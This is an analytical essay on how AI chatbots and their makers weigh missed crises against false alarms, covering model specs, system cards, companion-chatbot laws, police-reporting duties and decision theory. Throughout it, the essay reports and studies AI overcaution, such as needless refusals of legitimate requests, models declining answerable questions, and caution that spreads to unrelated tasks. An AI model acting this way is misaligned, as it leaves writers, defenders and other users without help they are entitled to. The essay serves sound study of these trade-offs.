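OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec described harmful instructions as "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a new version organised around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not act as if the user had already decided against sending it.

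This is good guidance for the email, where it is clear what the user is about to do, but it is less useful for the message about letters left on a table, where it is unclear whether anyone is about to act. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's treatment is more direct. Askell and Carlsmith list "assuming bad intent on thin evidence" and refusing to engage with fiction among familiar forms of overcaution. They add that Claude isn't the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic and the businesses that deploy Claude have their own. These other safeguards raise the threshold for how likely misuse must be before Claude should refuse. Suppose a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 99. The threshold is then 1%. If a separate filter would stop nine in ten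 dangerous answers anyway, Claude's refusal prevents only 9.9 units on average, and the threshold rises to about 9%.

The constitution also covers the opposite error, failing to act. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if a business instructs otherwise. The constitution governs what Claude does, but Anthropic's staff follow other policies when they ban a user or call the police.

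Google's stated goal is for Gemini to be helpful while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm. Its guidelines list what Gemini should not produce, including instructions for self-harm. They allow for educational and artistic contexts, which should help a novelist, but don't describe how a mistaken refusal affects people.

### What system cards report

Some developers measure needless refusals, though no law requires it, and report them in their system cards. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. In longer test conversations, it responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the older Claude Opus 4.1.

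The 0.075% figure is reassuring only if the harmless test messages were hard to tell from dangerous ones. A farewell letter written for a novel is harder to recognise as harmless than a student's question about suicide statistics. In the test with network defenders described earlier, an older Claude model refused 19.5% of legitimate requests, many of which resembled an attacker's. The single score for longer conversations doesn't separate two kinds of inappropriate response, missing a crisis and treating an ordinary conversation as one.

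OpenAI's system card for its o1 model (December 2024) reported separately how often the model avoided unsafe answers and how often it answered harmless requests. For the main tests of forbidden content, the GPT-5 system card (August 2025) reported only whether the answers were safe.

One likely reason is that GPT-5 gives more partial answers, which are harder to classify as refusals. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could be for a national holiday or for a bomb. According to OpenAI, training a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe makes it both safer and more helpful than training it to refuse. That is an improvement, but it also makes the remaining false alarms harder to see, because users who get a partial answer are no longer counted as refused.

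System cards also leave out errors made after the model has replied. Separate software and human reviewers handle alerts to parents and reports to the police, so a model's card can show excellent results even if the company reports the wrong people.

### The laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline, and the company must publish the protocol's details on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

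The law doesn't distinguish a user's own words from a character's, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to show the hotline number whenever a character in a story wants to die. The ban on producing suicidal content could have a worse effect. If the company reads it broadly, the chatbot might refuse to write the scene.

From 1 July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service, describe their protocols, and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". They don't have to state how many of the referred users were in crisis, or how many users in crisis received no referral.

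The number of referrals is a poor measure of protection. At ChatGPT's estimated rate of suicidal messages, a company using the filter from the first section would report about 1,045 referrals per 100,000 messages, and 45 of those referrals would be correct. If the company lowered the filter's criterion until the hit rate was 99% and the false-alarm rate 10%, it would report about 10,000 referrals, but only four or five of the additional ones would be correct and about 9,000 would be false alarms.

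New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. The chatbot must also tell users that it isn't human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Companies don't have to report how often they refer users, so the state can't use company figures to count missed cases or mistaken referrals.

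Newsom did consider the harm of excessive protection when he vetoed another bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom warned in his veto message that such broad restrictions could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of the products. A company can hardly show that a chatbot will never make a particular mistake, so the safest way to comply would have been to exclude every child, including those the chatbot would have helped.

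### The European Union: appeals against the milder step

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Under Article 18, a service that stores users' content must promptly inform the police or courts when it becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. "Suspicion" is a lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", but it must concern a crime, so suicidal thoughts alone don't create the duty.

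Suppose a platform mistakes a short story posted by a writer in Lyon for a murder plan. If it suspends her account, it must give her the reasons and allow her at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and she can then take the dispute to an independent body. If the platform also reports her to the police, Article 18 doesn't require it to tell her, and she can't appeal the report. The law therefore gives her more protection against losing her account than against a police visit. Keeping the report secret can be justified while police look for a real attacker, but that doesn't justify never telling her.

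Article 15 requires yearly reports on content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. It does not list police reports among the things to count. The Act also does not define the error rate, so a company using the filter just described could honestly report either that it judges 99% of all messages correctly or that 96% of its alarms are false.

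People disagree about how far these duties cover a private conversation with a chatbot. The complaint procedure applies to platforms that spread content to the public, and an ordinary chat doesn't do that. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists reports under the Act for 2024 and 2025, so the company accepts that the Act covers at least part of its business. A wrongly suspected user needs a way to object, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. Tech Policy Press argues that users of language models need the same for harmful output.

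### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

At the time of the Tumbler Ridge killings, Canadian law did not require OpenAI to report the attacker's account. The law still required no such reports in late May 2026, when Giansante (2026) called for enforceable reporting duties in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had already said it was unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report. Federal officials and OpenAI had reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decided whether to notify the police, but OpenAI had not yet published a plan.

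Other proposals focus on the product. Local chambers of commerce wanted to ban children under 16 from using AI tools. Giansante considers this insufficient because a ban wouldn't specify what a company should do when it detects danger. A bill for an Online Harms Act died in January 2025, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged the government to include consumer chatbots in a new version immediately.

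The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* later tested four chatbots against seven harms named in Canada's online safety legislation. About one in three attempts to obtain harmful content succeeded. In response to one request, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, and Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start. Blocking counts as protection in such a test, though the same block could turn away a victim looking for help.

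Giansante compares AI companies to banks, which must report suspicious transactions, and to health professionals, who must report patients they believe are seriously dangerous. She is right that other industries don't set their own reporting thresholds. But both comparisons show what can happen when the law punishes only failures to report.

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, a median of 4% of a bank's reports led to follow-up from law enforcement. Some of the others may still have been useful, since investigators can search them later. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains how banks can come to file too many reports. A bank that faces a large fine for each crime it fails to report will report weaker and weaker suspicions. In the extreme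 case it reports everything, and the police can no longer use its reports to decide where to look. He suggests combining smaller fines with a fee for each report, so that false alarms also cost the bank money.

The evidence on health professionals is more worrying but less certain. After a California court ruled in 1976 that therapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, many states adopted similar duties. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared states over time and found that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped telling therapists about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. A comparison of states can't rule out every other cause, and the finding may not apply to chatbots. Still, a duty to report could make ChatGPT's most dangerous users less willing to mention violent thoughts.

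A Canadian law could avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to record what happened after each report. Having outside experts assess conversations also has an advantage over a simple duty to report, because experts who don't work for the company have less reason to protect it from a lawsuit. But more people would then read private conversations, most of which would probably turn out to be harmless.

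### What OpenAI has promised to publish

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new one every six months. It will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers. It will describe policy changes and include "relevant data". The company has not said which figures it will publish, and Rijo points out that a promise of "meaningful findings" leaves OpenAI to decide what is meaningful.

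OpenAI did not report how many chats were ended or accounts paused in its October announcement, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) observes. The company is still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably", so readers can't assume that the detection works well, and an error rate is more important as a result.

The report will also contain anonymised examples of how "violence-related harm manifests". By that description, they will be cases of real danger, so readers will learn as little about mistaken referrals from them as from the two successes that OpenAI cited in October. Ten randomly chosen referrals, with what the police found in each, would be more informative.

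The figures OpenAI publishes now mostly cover government requests. OpenAI says it received 620 requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026. The same page doesn't include the number of OpenAI's own referrals to police, which exceeded 200 in the following three months. These figures suggest that OpenAI now contacts the authorities about possible violence much more often than they contact OpenAI in an emergency.

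The page also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, but not how many were mistaken, which police can sometimes determine. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (2022) obtained figures for about 4,200 reports that Irish police received from the clearing house in 2020. About 20% contained abuse material and about 11% were clear false alarms, such as pictures of children playing on a beach. Those reports came from many companies and mostly concerned images, so the rates don't apply to threats in a chat. But since a police force can sort thousands of reports this way, OpenAI could ask for the same information about 200 reports.

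### Who pays for each error

When an AI system misses a danger, people can be hurt, and the company can face a lawsuit and press coverage. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a Finnish 16-year-old who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. It also reports that the family of a child critically wounded in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada sued OpenAI. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies demanding stronger safeguards against gun violence. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) links the letters to the Canadian shooting and to suicides in Florida and Texas, all cases in which protection failed.

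In the United States, Section 230 generally shields social media platforms from liability for what users post. Legal experts largely agree that it won't protect AI companies from liability for what their chatbots write, according to Tech Policy Press.

A false alarm rarely leads to a lawsuit. A writer who loses an afternoon to one has no damages worth suing over, and often can't tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary fault spoiled the scene. It is also hard to tell who is responsible. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) describes accountability as spread among executives and system designers, in products where every interaction is unique. Aaronson and Moreno followed it in November with a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation on how three developers handle violent content.

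Suppose that one missed crisis in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit costing the company $10 million, and that each needless helpline notice costs it 10 cents because some users leave. A missed crisis then costs the company $10,000 on average, so showing the notice lowers its expected costs whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 1 in 100,000. About 1 message in 2,000 comes from someone with suicidal thoughts, so a company that considered only its own costs would put the notice under every message.

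No major chatbot does that, so liability can't be the whole explanation. Some companies may care about their users. Companies also lose money when a chatbot refuses needlessly, because customers can go to a competitor. This may be why developers measure needless refusals more than any other false alarm. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers away from AI would leave them less prepared for adult life. The company says that nearly 9 in 10 teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The argument is reasonable, and it also serves OpenAI's commercial interest in keeping millions of users.

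A mistaken police report, by contrast, loses the company at most one customer, and that person often prefers to keep quiet. Yet OpenAI gave the distress of an unannounced police visit as a reason for restraint, which is hard to explain if a company worries only about failing to report real threats. Giansante's explanation is that incentives favour inaction where no law requires a report and nobody learns about the ones a company didn't make, because the company loses nothing by staying silent.

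Both accounts can be true at different times. Staying silent about flagged accounts does a company little harm while the public doesn't know about them, but a great deal once a journalist connects one to a massacre. But OpenAI had already relaxed its referral criteria before the killings in Tumbler Ridge, so it changed course without that publicity.

False alarms can also reach the news when the person affected knows what happened and is willing to talk. In 2022 the New York Times reported that a San Francisco father had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. He could trace the error because Google told him why it had closed the account and the police later told him about their investigation. People don't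 have this information when a chatbot gives them a worse answer, or when their parents receive an alert and never mention it.

### Strict defaults while systems discriminate poorly

The best defence of an overcautious policy is that it is temporary. When a system can't yet tell a suicidal user from a novelist, annoying many novelists may be better than letting one user die, and the company can relax the policy as the system improves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this case on 14 October 2025. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and acknowledged that this made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He planned to relax most of the restrictions because the company now had better tools.

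The threshold formula supports this defence in some cases. If a system can't tell at all which messages come from people in danger, every message has the same probability of danger, the base rate, and the system can only act on all of them or none. In the first section's example, the threshold for showing a helpline number is about 2%. This just about justifies showing it to everyone on the crisis forum, where 2% of messages come from people in danger, but at ChatGPT's rate of 0.05%, the system should show it to nobody.

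A strict default can still make sense at that low base rate if the step is mild enough. A permanent line of small print with the helpline number might do 0.02 units of harm to someone who doesn't need it, which lowers the threshold to 0.04%, just below the base rate. Refusing all dark fiction or calling the police about every dark message would do far too much harm to be justified at that rate. When a system is poor at telling who is in danger, the defence of a strict default therefore covers mild steps or places where danger is common. For severe steps such as police referrals, the system's unreliability is a reason to hold back.

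Anyone who uses the defence also needs to know when it no longer applies. Altman gave no figures for how many healthy users the restrictions had affected or how well the new tools distinguished them from users in crisis. If a company counts only missed crises, the number will fall each time it tightens its rules and rise each time it relaxes them, so it will never see a reason to relax them.

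## Choosing a protective step when the situation is uncertain

Once a company has decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, it must build a system that acts on that judgment. Research from 2026 suggests that this takes more than writing the ratio into a prompt. It also helps to choose steps that do little harm when the system is wrong.

### Can a model apply the costs it is given?

The threshold formula needs only a probability and two costs. Yamin and colleagues (see the first section) tested whether six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families could use it. They wrote up 200 cases from 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. Before mentioning any stakes, they asked each model five times for the probability of the event and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same facts and one of five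 cost pairs, which set thresholds from 9% to 91%. They also described each decision in eight ways, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or choosing between a flat fee and payment by results.

When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Larger models were hardly better. Mentioning the consequences also shifted the stated probability by about 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. Step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% in three of the models, but the other three still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions.

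The researchers then trained the models on worked examples that used each model's own probability throughout the calculation. After training, the three stronger models got fewer than 2% of decisions wrong when the wording was familiar. The skill carried over to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the costs. When the wording was unlike any in the training, three of the trained models did worse than they had with a step-by-step prompt alone.

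In the test with missing costs described in the first section, half of the cases lacked one or both of the two costs. Untrained models that answered immediately correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for one model and at least 93% for the other five, but the trained models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases that included both. The best arrangement used one model to check that both costs were present and then a second to decide. It handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly for five of the six models.

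Larger models can also be poor at deciding when to hold back. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal because information was missing or a premise was false. A correct answer or a justified refusal earned 1 point, and a needless refusal lost 2. A wrong answer lost points according to how serious its consequences would be. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%. But GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, while Gemini declined 92% and got the higher overall score, 0.82 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

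More reasoning didn't reliably help. In four models tested with and without it, reasoning raised the share of correct answers by 7 to 18 percentage points but lowered the share of justified refusals by 9 to 24. The test contained more unanswerable questions than most real services receive, so its ranking favours cautious models.

The penalty for needless refusals strongly affects how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points. If needless refusals carry no penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. With a 2-point penalty, the required confidence falls to 73%. A developer who forgets this penalty will therefore build a model that withholds many answers with an 80% chance of being right.

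### Caution spreads more easily than judgement

Dong and colleagues, whose questions about humidifiers and other tools appeared in the first section, also made four models permanently more likely to act. They adjusted the internal activations of a copy of each model, then trained the original to imitate the copy. The trained models also became more likely to act on six unrelated benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers scored. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had acted too rarely. Where it had already acted too often, accuracy hardly changed or fell by up to four points, except in one case where it fell by about ten.

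Training on correct answers had a narrower effect. It raised accuracy on new questions about tools by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement in discrimination did not carry over to the other benchmarks. If protective actions follow the same pattern, making a model more careful with suicidal messages may also make it more careful with questions about weedkiller, where it may already be too careful.

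Dong and colleagues found that pushing five models towards acting lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Using 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push was a partial remedy, and accuracy then fell in only one combination. They also found that four models seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred the word "No". This became clear when the researchers asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" was an answer in favour of using it.

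Some systems have nobody to consult and must either allow or block every message. For such systems, Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, set a budget for the share of allowed inputs that turn out to be dangerous and compared three ways of choosing the cut-off. The simplest is to trust the model's probabilities, so a 5% budget means allowing every input the model rates as less than 5% likely to be dangerous. This exceeded the budget in 42% of the settings where they could measure the result. Picking a cut-off that had stayed within the budget on a labelled sample exceeded it in 52%.

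The third method accepts a cut-off only if a statistical test on the sample supports it. It exceeded the budget in just 8% of settings but raised more false alarms. In 129 of 282 settings no cut-off passed the test, so the system had to take the cautious action every time, which for a message filter means blocking everything. With a 5% budget, this happened in 37 of 47 settings. The test needs a lot of data. At the study's confidence level, even a sample with no missed dangers must include at least 45 allowed messages to support a 5% budget, and about 2,300 to support a 0.1% budget.

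The kind of budget also matters. In the moderation and safety datasets, 44% to 67% of the test inputs were dangerous. But on a service where 0.05% of messages are dangerous, a system could allow everything, stay within a 0.1% budget and miss every person in danger. For rare dangers, a company should instead limit the share of dangerous messages that get through.

### One message and four possible steps

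Suppose a chatbot is helping with a story and receives the message from the first section: "I've left the letters on the table. Nobody should wait up for me." The system can continue the story or take one of four steps. The values are invented, and each higher step is assumed to do more for a person in crisis.

| Response | Benefit if the user is in crisis | Harm if not | Best when the chance of a crisis is |
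|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | below 2% |
| Show a helpline number beside the reply | 50 | 1 | 2% to 9% |
| Pause the story and offer to connect the user to a counsellor | 70 | 3 | 9% to 38% |
| Alert a contact whom the user has chosen | 90 | 15 | 38% to 76% |
| Call the police | 110 | 80 | above 76% |

As in the first section, each boundary comes from comparing a step with the one before it. Compared with pausing the story, alerting the contact adds 20 units of benefit if the concern is correct and 12 units of harm if it is mistaken, so it is worthwhile when the probability that the concern is correct is above 12/32, or about 38%.

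When an intermediate step is missing, the more severe step becomes the best choice at a lower probability. If the user has never named a contact, calling the police becomes the best choice at 66% instead of 76%. Some people will therefore get a police visit only because the company offered no step between a counsellor and the police.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied the same reasoning to office software. His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar when it was high. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week, in line with Horvitz's preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly. He also noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating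 on something else, which raises the threshold for acting.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is useful only if the answer could change which step the AI takes. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, set out the general problem, in which a decision-maker can at each stage either act or accept a loss to get more information. Suppose a filter has flagged the message about the letters and the chance of a crisis is 4%, roughly what the filter from the first section would give at ChatGPT's rate of suicidal messages. If the AI doesn't ask a question, its best step is to give the helpline number, which gains about 1 unit on average.

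The chatbot could ask whether the line is about the user. As before, 90% of people in crisis give a worrying answer, and so do 10% of the others. A worrying answer raises the chance of a crisis to 27%, so the chatbot should pause the story and offer a counsellor. A reassuring answer lowers it to 0.5%, so the chatbot should carry on. Asking raises the average gain to 2.2 units, so it is worthwhile if the question itself does less than about 1.2 units of harm per user. But 4 of every 40 people in crisis say they are fine and get no phone number, which is a good reason to leave a discreet one on the screen.

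Asking the same question doesn't help when a crisis is very unlikely or very likely, because the answer wouldn't change what the chatbot does. If the chance of a crisis is below 0.2%, even a worrying answer leaves it under 2%, and the chatbot carries on as before. Asking every user who sends an ordinary message would only annoy people. If the user has just described swallowing a box of tablets and the chance is 98%, a denial would still leave it at 84%, so the chatbot should call for help whatever the user replies.

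Between those extremes, waiting for a reply can itself cause harm. At a 60% chance of a crisis, alerting the contact at once gains 48 units. Asking first and then choosing the best step gains 59 if the delay is harmless, but asking first is worse if the delay harms a person in crisis by more than about 19 units. In that case, the system can alert the contact immediately and ask its question while the contact is on the way.

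The system also has to decide how to interpret silence. When a user ignored a question from LookOut, a calendar program, its animated assistant made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. That response is appropriate for scheduling, but someone who has taken an overdose may have stopped replying because they are unconscious.

### Undoing a step, or handing it to a person

A protective step does less harm if a wrongly suspected user can reverse it. Suppose suspending an account prevents 60 units of harm when the danger is real and causes 40 when it isn't. Suspension then prevents more harm than it causes, on average, if the probability of danger is above 40%. If four in five wrongly suspended users can restore their accounts with a quick check, and each of them suffers 5 units of harm instead of 40, the average harm from a wrongful suspension falls to 12 units and the threshold falls to about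 17%.

Dangerous users can take the same check, though. If half of them get back in, the benefit falls to 30 units and the threshold rises to 29%. An easy way to undo a step is therefore most useful when harmless users are much more likely than dangerous ones to pass the check. Other steps can't be reversed because people will remember them, such as telling a father that his daughter is suicidal or sending a police car that the neighbours see.

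Human review can catch some mistakes before they do harm. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) worked out when a model should hand its decision to a person. If a mistake is four times as bad as having a person review the decision, the model should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. They tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, telling each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini stopped handing over most decisions once that accuracy reached about 53%, while four of the models stopped only when it was above 90%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted the accuracy at which it stopped.

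Telling GPT-5-mini about the four-to-one penalty raised its share of correct choices between acting and handing over from 65% to 76%, and having it reason more as well raised the share to 87%. A smaller Qwen model improved substantially only when it was both told the penalty and given time to reason. After training on worked calculations, it chose correctly almost every time. Its score fell to about 84% when the prompt no longer stated the likely accuracy, which a model usually won't know when it reads a suicidal message.

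The 75% threshold also assumes that the reviewer is always right, which was true by definition in this study because it treated people's decisions as the correct answers. If reviewers are right only 90% of the time, review is less valuable and the threshold falls to 65%. It falls further if reviewers take so long that the danger has passed or the harm is done.

Telling the user what the system has done gives them a chance to correct it. LookOut offered a mild version of this in its manual mode. When it would otherwise have acted, it could put a red check mark on its icon, and the user could point at the icon to see the action it would have taken. A chatbot could similarly display a small label such as "treating this as fiction". A novelist would ignore the label, but a person in danger could tap it to say that the story was about them, so it might also prevent some misses.

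### When no probability can be trusted

A rough probability is often enough to choose among the four steps. Any figure from 2% to 9% leads to the helpline number, so a company doesn't need to decide between 3% and 8%. But for a new product or a new kind of danger, even a rough range may be guesswork, and decision theorists have proposed rules that don't require one.

Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) developed the idea of choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. This rule is called maximin when it is applied to gains instead of losses. Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) is the usual source for minimax regret. An action's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same situation. The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

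The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration says governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue the activity.

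The table applies these rules to the message about the letters. The user may be suicidal, hiding from a violent partner or writing a novel, and nobody knows how likely each is. The numbers are invented and measure total harm, including harm the chatbot can't prevent. A number of 60 or more means someone may die.

| | Suicidal | Hiding from a partner | Writing a novel | Worst harm | Largest regret |
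|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carry on** | 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| **Show a helpline number** | 90 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 30 |
| **Call the user's home** | 60 | 85 | 5 | 85 | 75 |

Maximin selects calling the home, because its worst harm, 85, is the smallest of the three. Minimax regret selects giving the helpline number. A strong precautionary rule, "do nothing that might lead to a death", rules out all three responses, so it gives no answer.

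Maximin and minimax regret also have faults. Under maximin, the company would call the home to reduce the worst-case harm from 90 to 85, even though the call would do 75 units of extra harm to someone in hiding. Under minimax regret, adding an option that is then rejected can change the choice among the others. Suppose the company could also trace the user's phone, with harms of 5, 100 and 20 in the three situations. The largest regret is now 95 for carrying on, 85 for the helpline number, 75 for calling the home and 90 for tracing the phone. The company would now call the home instead of giving the helpline number, although the harms of those two options are unchanged. In the 1972 edition of his book, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

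Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued against strong precaution in general. Every course of action carries some risk, he argued, so the principle ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". It appears to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, often those that come to mind less easily. For example, a designer will think that precaution means calling the home after just reading about a suicide, but never calling after just reading about a murdered wife.

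In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel replied that the precautionary principle can give an answer if it meets two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that supports a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires preferring, among the precautions that pass this test, those with smaller drawbacks. Suppose the version is "if there is a plausible risk of death, take a step that reduces it". It supports calling the home because the user may be suicidal, but also counts against calling because the user may have a violent partner, so the call fails. Showing the number passes because it creates no plausible risk of death.

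This is a good reply to the charge of paralysis, but it depends on what counts as plausible. A partner might see the number on the screen and turn violent, and a looser standard of plausibility would rule out that step too. Somebody has to judge whether the possibility is too remote to matter, which is close to estimating a probability.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Steel discusses, would apply maximin only under four conditions: nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, its drawbacks are very small, and every alternative might be catastrophic. A driverless car that has just hit something unidentified comes close to meeting them, since a car that stays put can't drag anyone and usually only blocks a lane. Steel objects that such cases are easy, and that rules which give different answers elsewhere give the same answer here. Under minimax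 regret, the car would also stay where it is. This is useful for an engineer, who can choose what the car should do without settling which rule is best. But most of the steps in the table of four fail at least one condition. For example, giving someone a helpline number isn't sure to prevent a suicide, and the drawbacks of a police visit aren't small.

### Should harm caused by acting count for more?

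All the calculations so far count harm caused by a police visit the same as an equal harm that a visit would have prevented. But many people think the duty not to harm someone is stronger than the duty to help, and that murdering a person is worse than failing to rescue one. On this view, harm that a system causes by acting should carry extra weight, beyond how much the affected person minds it.

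The table shows how a weight on the harm of a false alarm changes two of the thresholds, each compared with carrying on.

| Weight on harm caused by acting | Threshold for the helpline number | Threshold for the police |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 2 | 4% | 59% |
| 5 | 9% | 78% |

The effect is stronger if the visit harms people in crisis as much as it harms others, as a forced entry might. The visit's benefit of 110 units would then be 190 units of rescue minus 80 units of harm. Doubling the weight on that harm raises the threshold for the police to 160/190, or 84%. With a weight above about 2.4, the police should stay away even from someone who is certainly suicidal.

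There is a reasonable case for giving the harm from a police visit some extra weight, because the user didn't ask for the visit and can't refuse it, and the company chose to initiate it. A person who dies because nobody intervened was already in danger before the company knew about them. A large weight is much harder to defend. At a weight of 5, the system would do nothing for a person with a 70% chance of being in crisis, even if the police were the only help available.

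Steel points out that this distinction is hard to use in defense of precaution, because a regulation is itself a government action. The duty not to cause harm therefore counts against regulation, and the case for it rests on the duty to protect. The same is true of calling the police or alerting a parent, so those who want more such steps can't also argue that harm caused by acting is especially bad.

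For refusals, the extra weight has the opposite effect. A chatbot withholds help when it refuses to answer a parent whose child has swallowed weedkiller, but contributes to a death when it answers a poisoner, so a strong duty not to cause harm would favour refusing. In the earlier example, answering did 100 units of harm and refusing did 1,989. Even if the chatbot were held as responsible for the poisoner's crime as if it had committed it, refusing would be the better choice only if harm caused by answering were given a weight above about 20.

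Continuing a story is also an action. If a suicidal user asks for a farewell letter in a character's voice, a chatbot that stays in the story writes that letter. If harm caused by acting counts for more than harm caused by failing to act, that extra weight applies to the letter too, which lowers the threshold for stopping.
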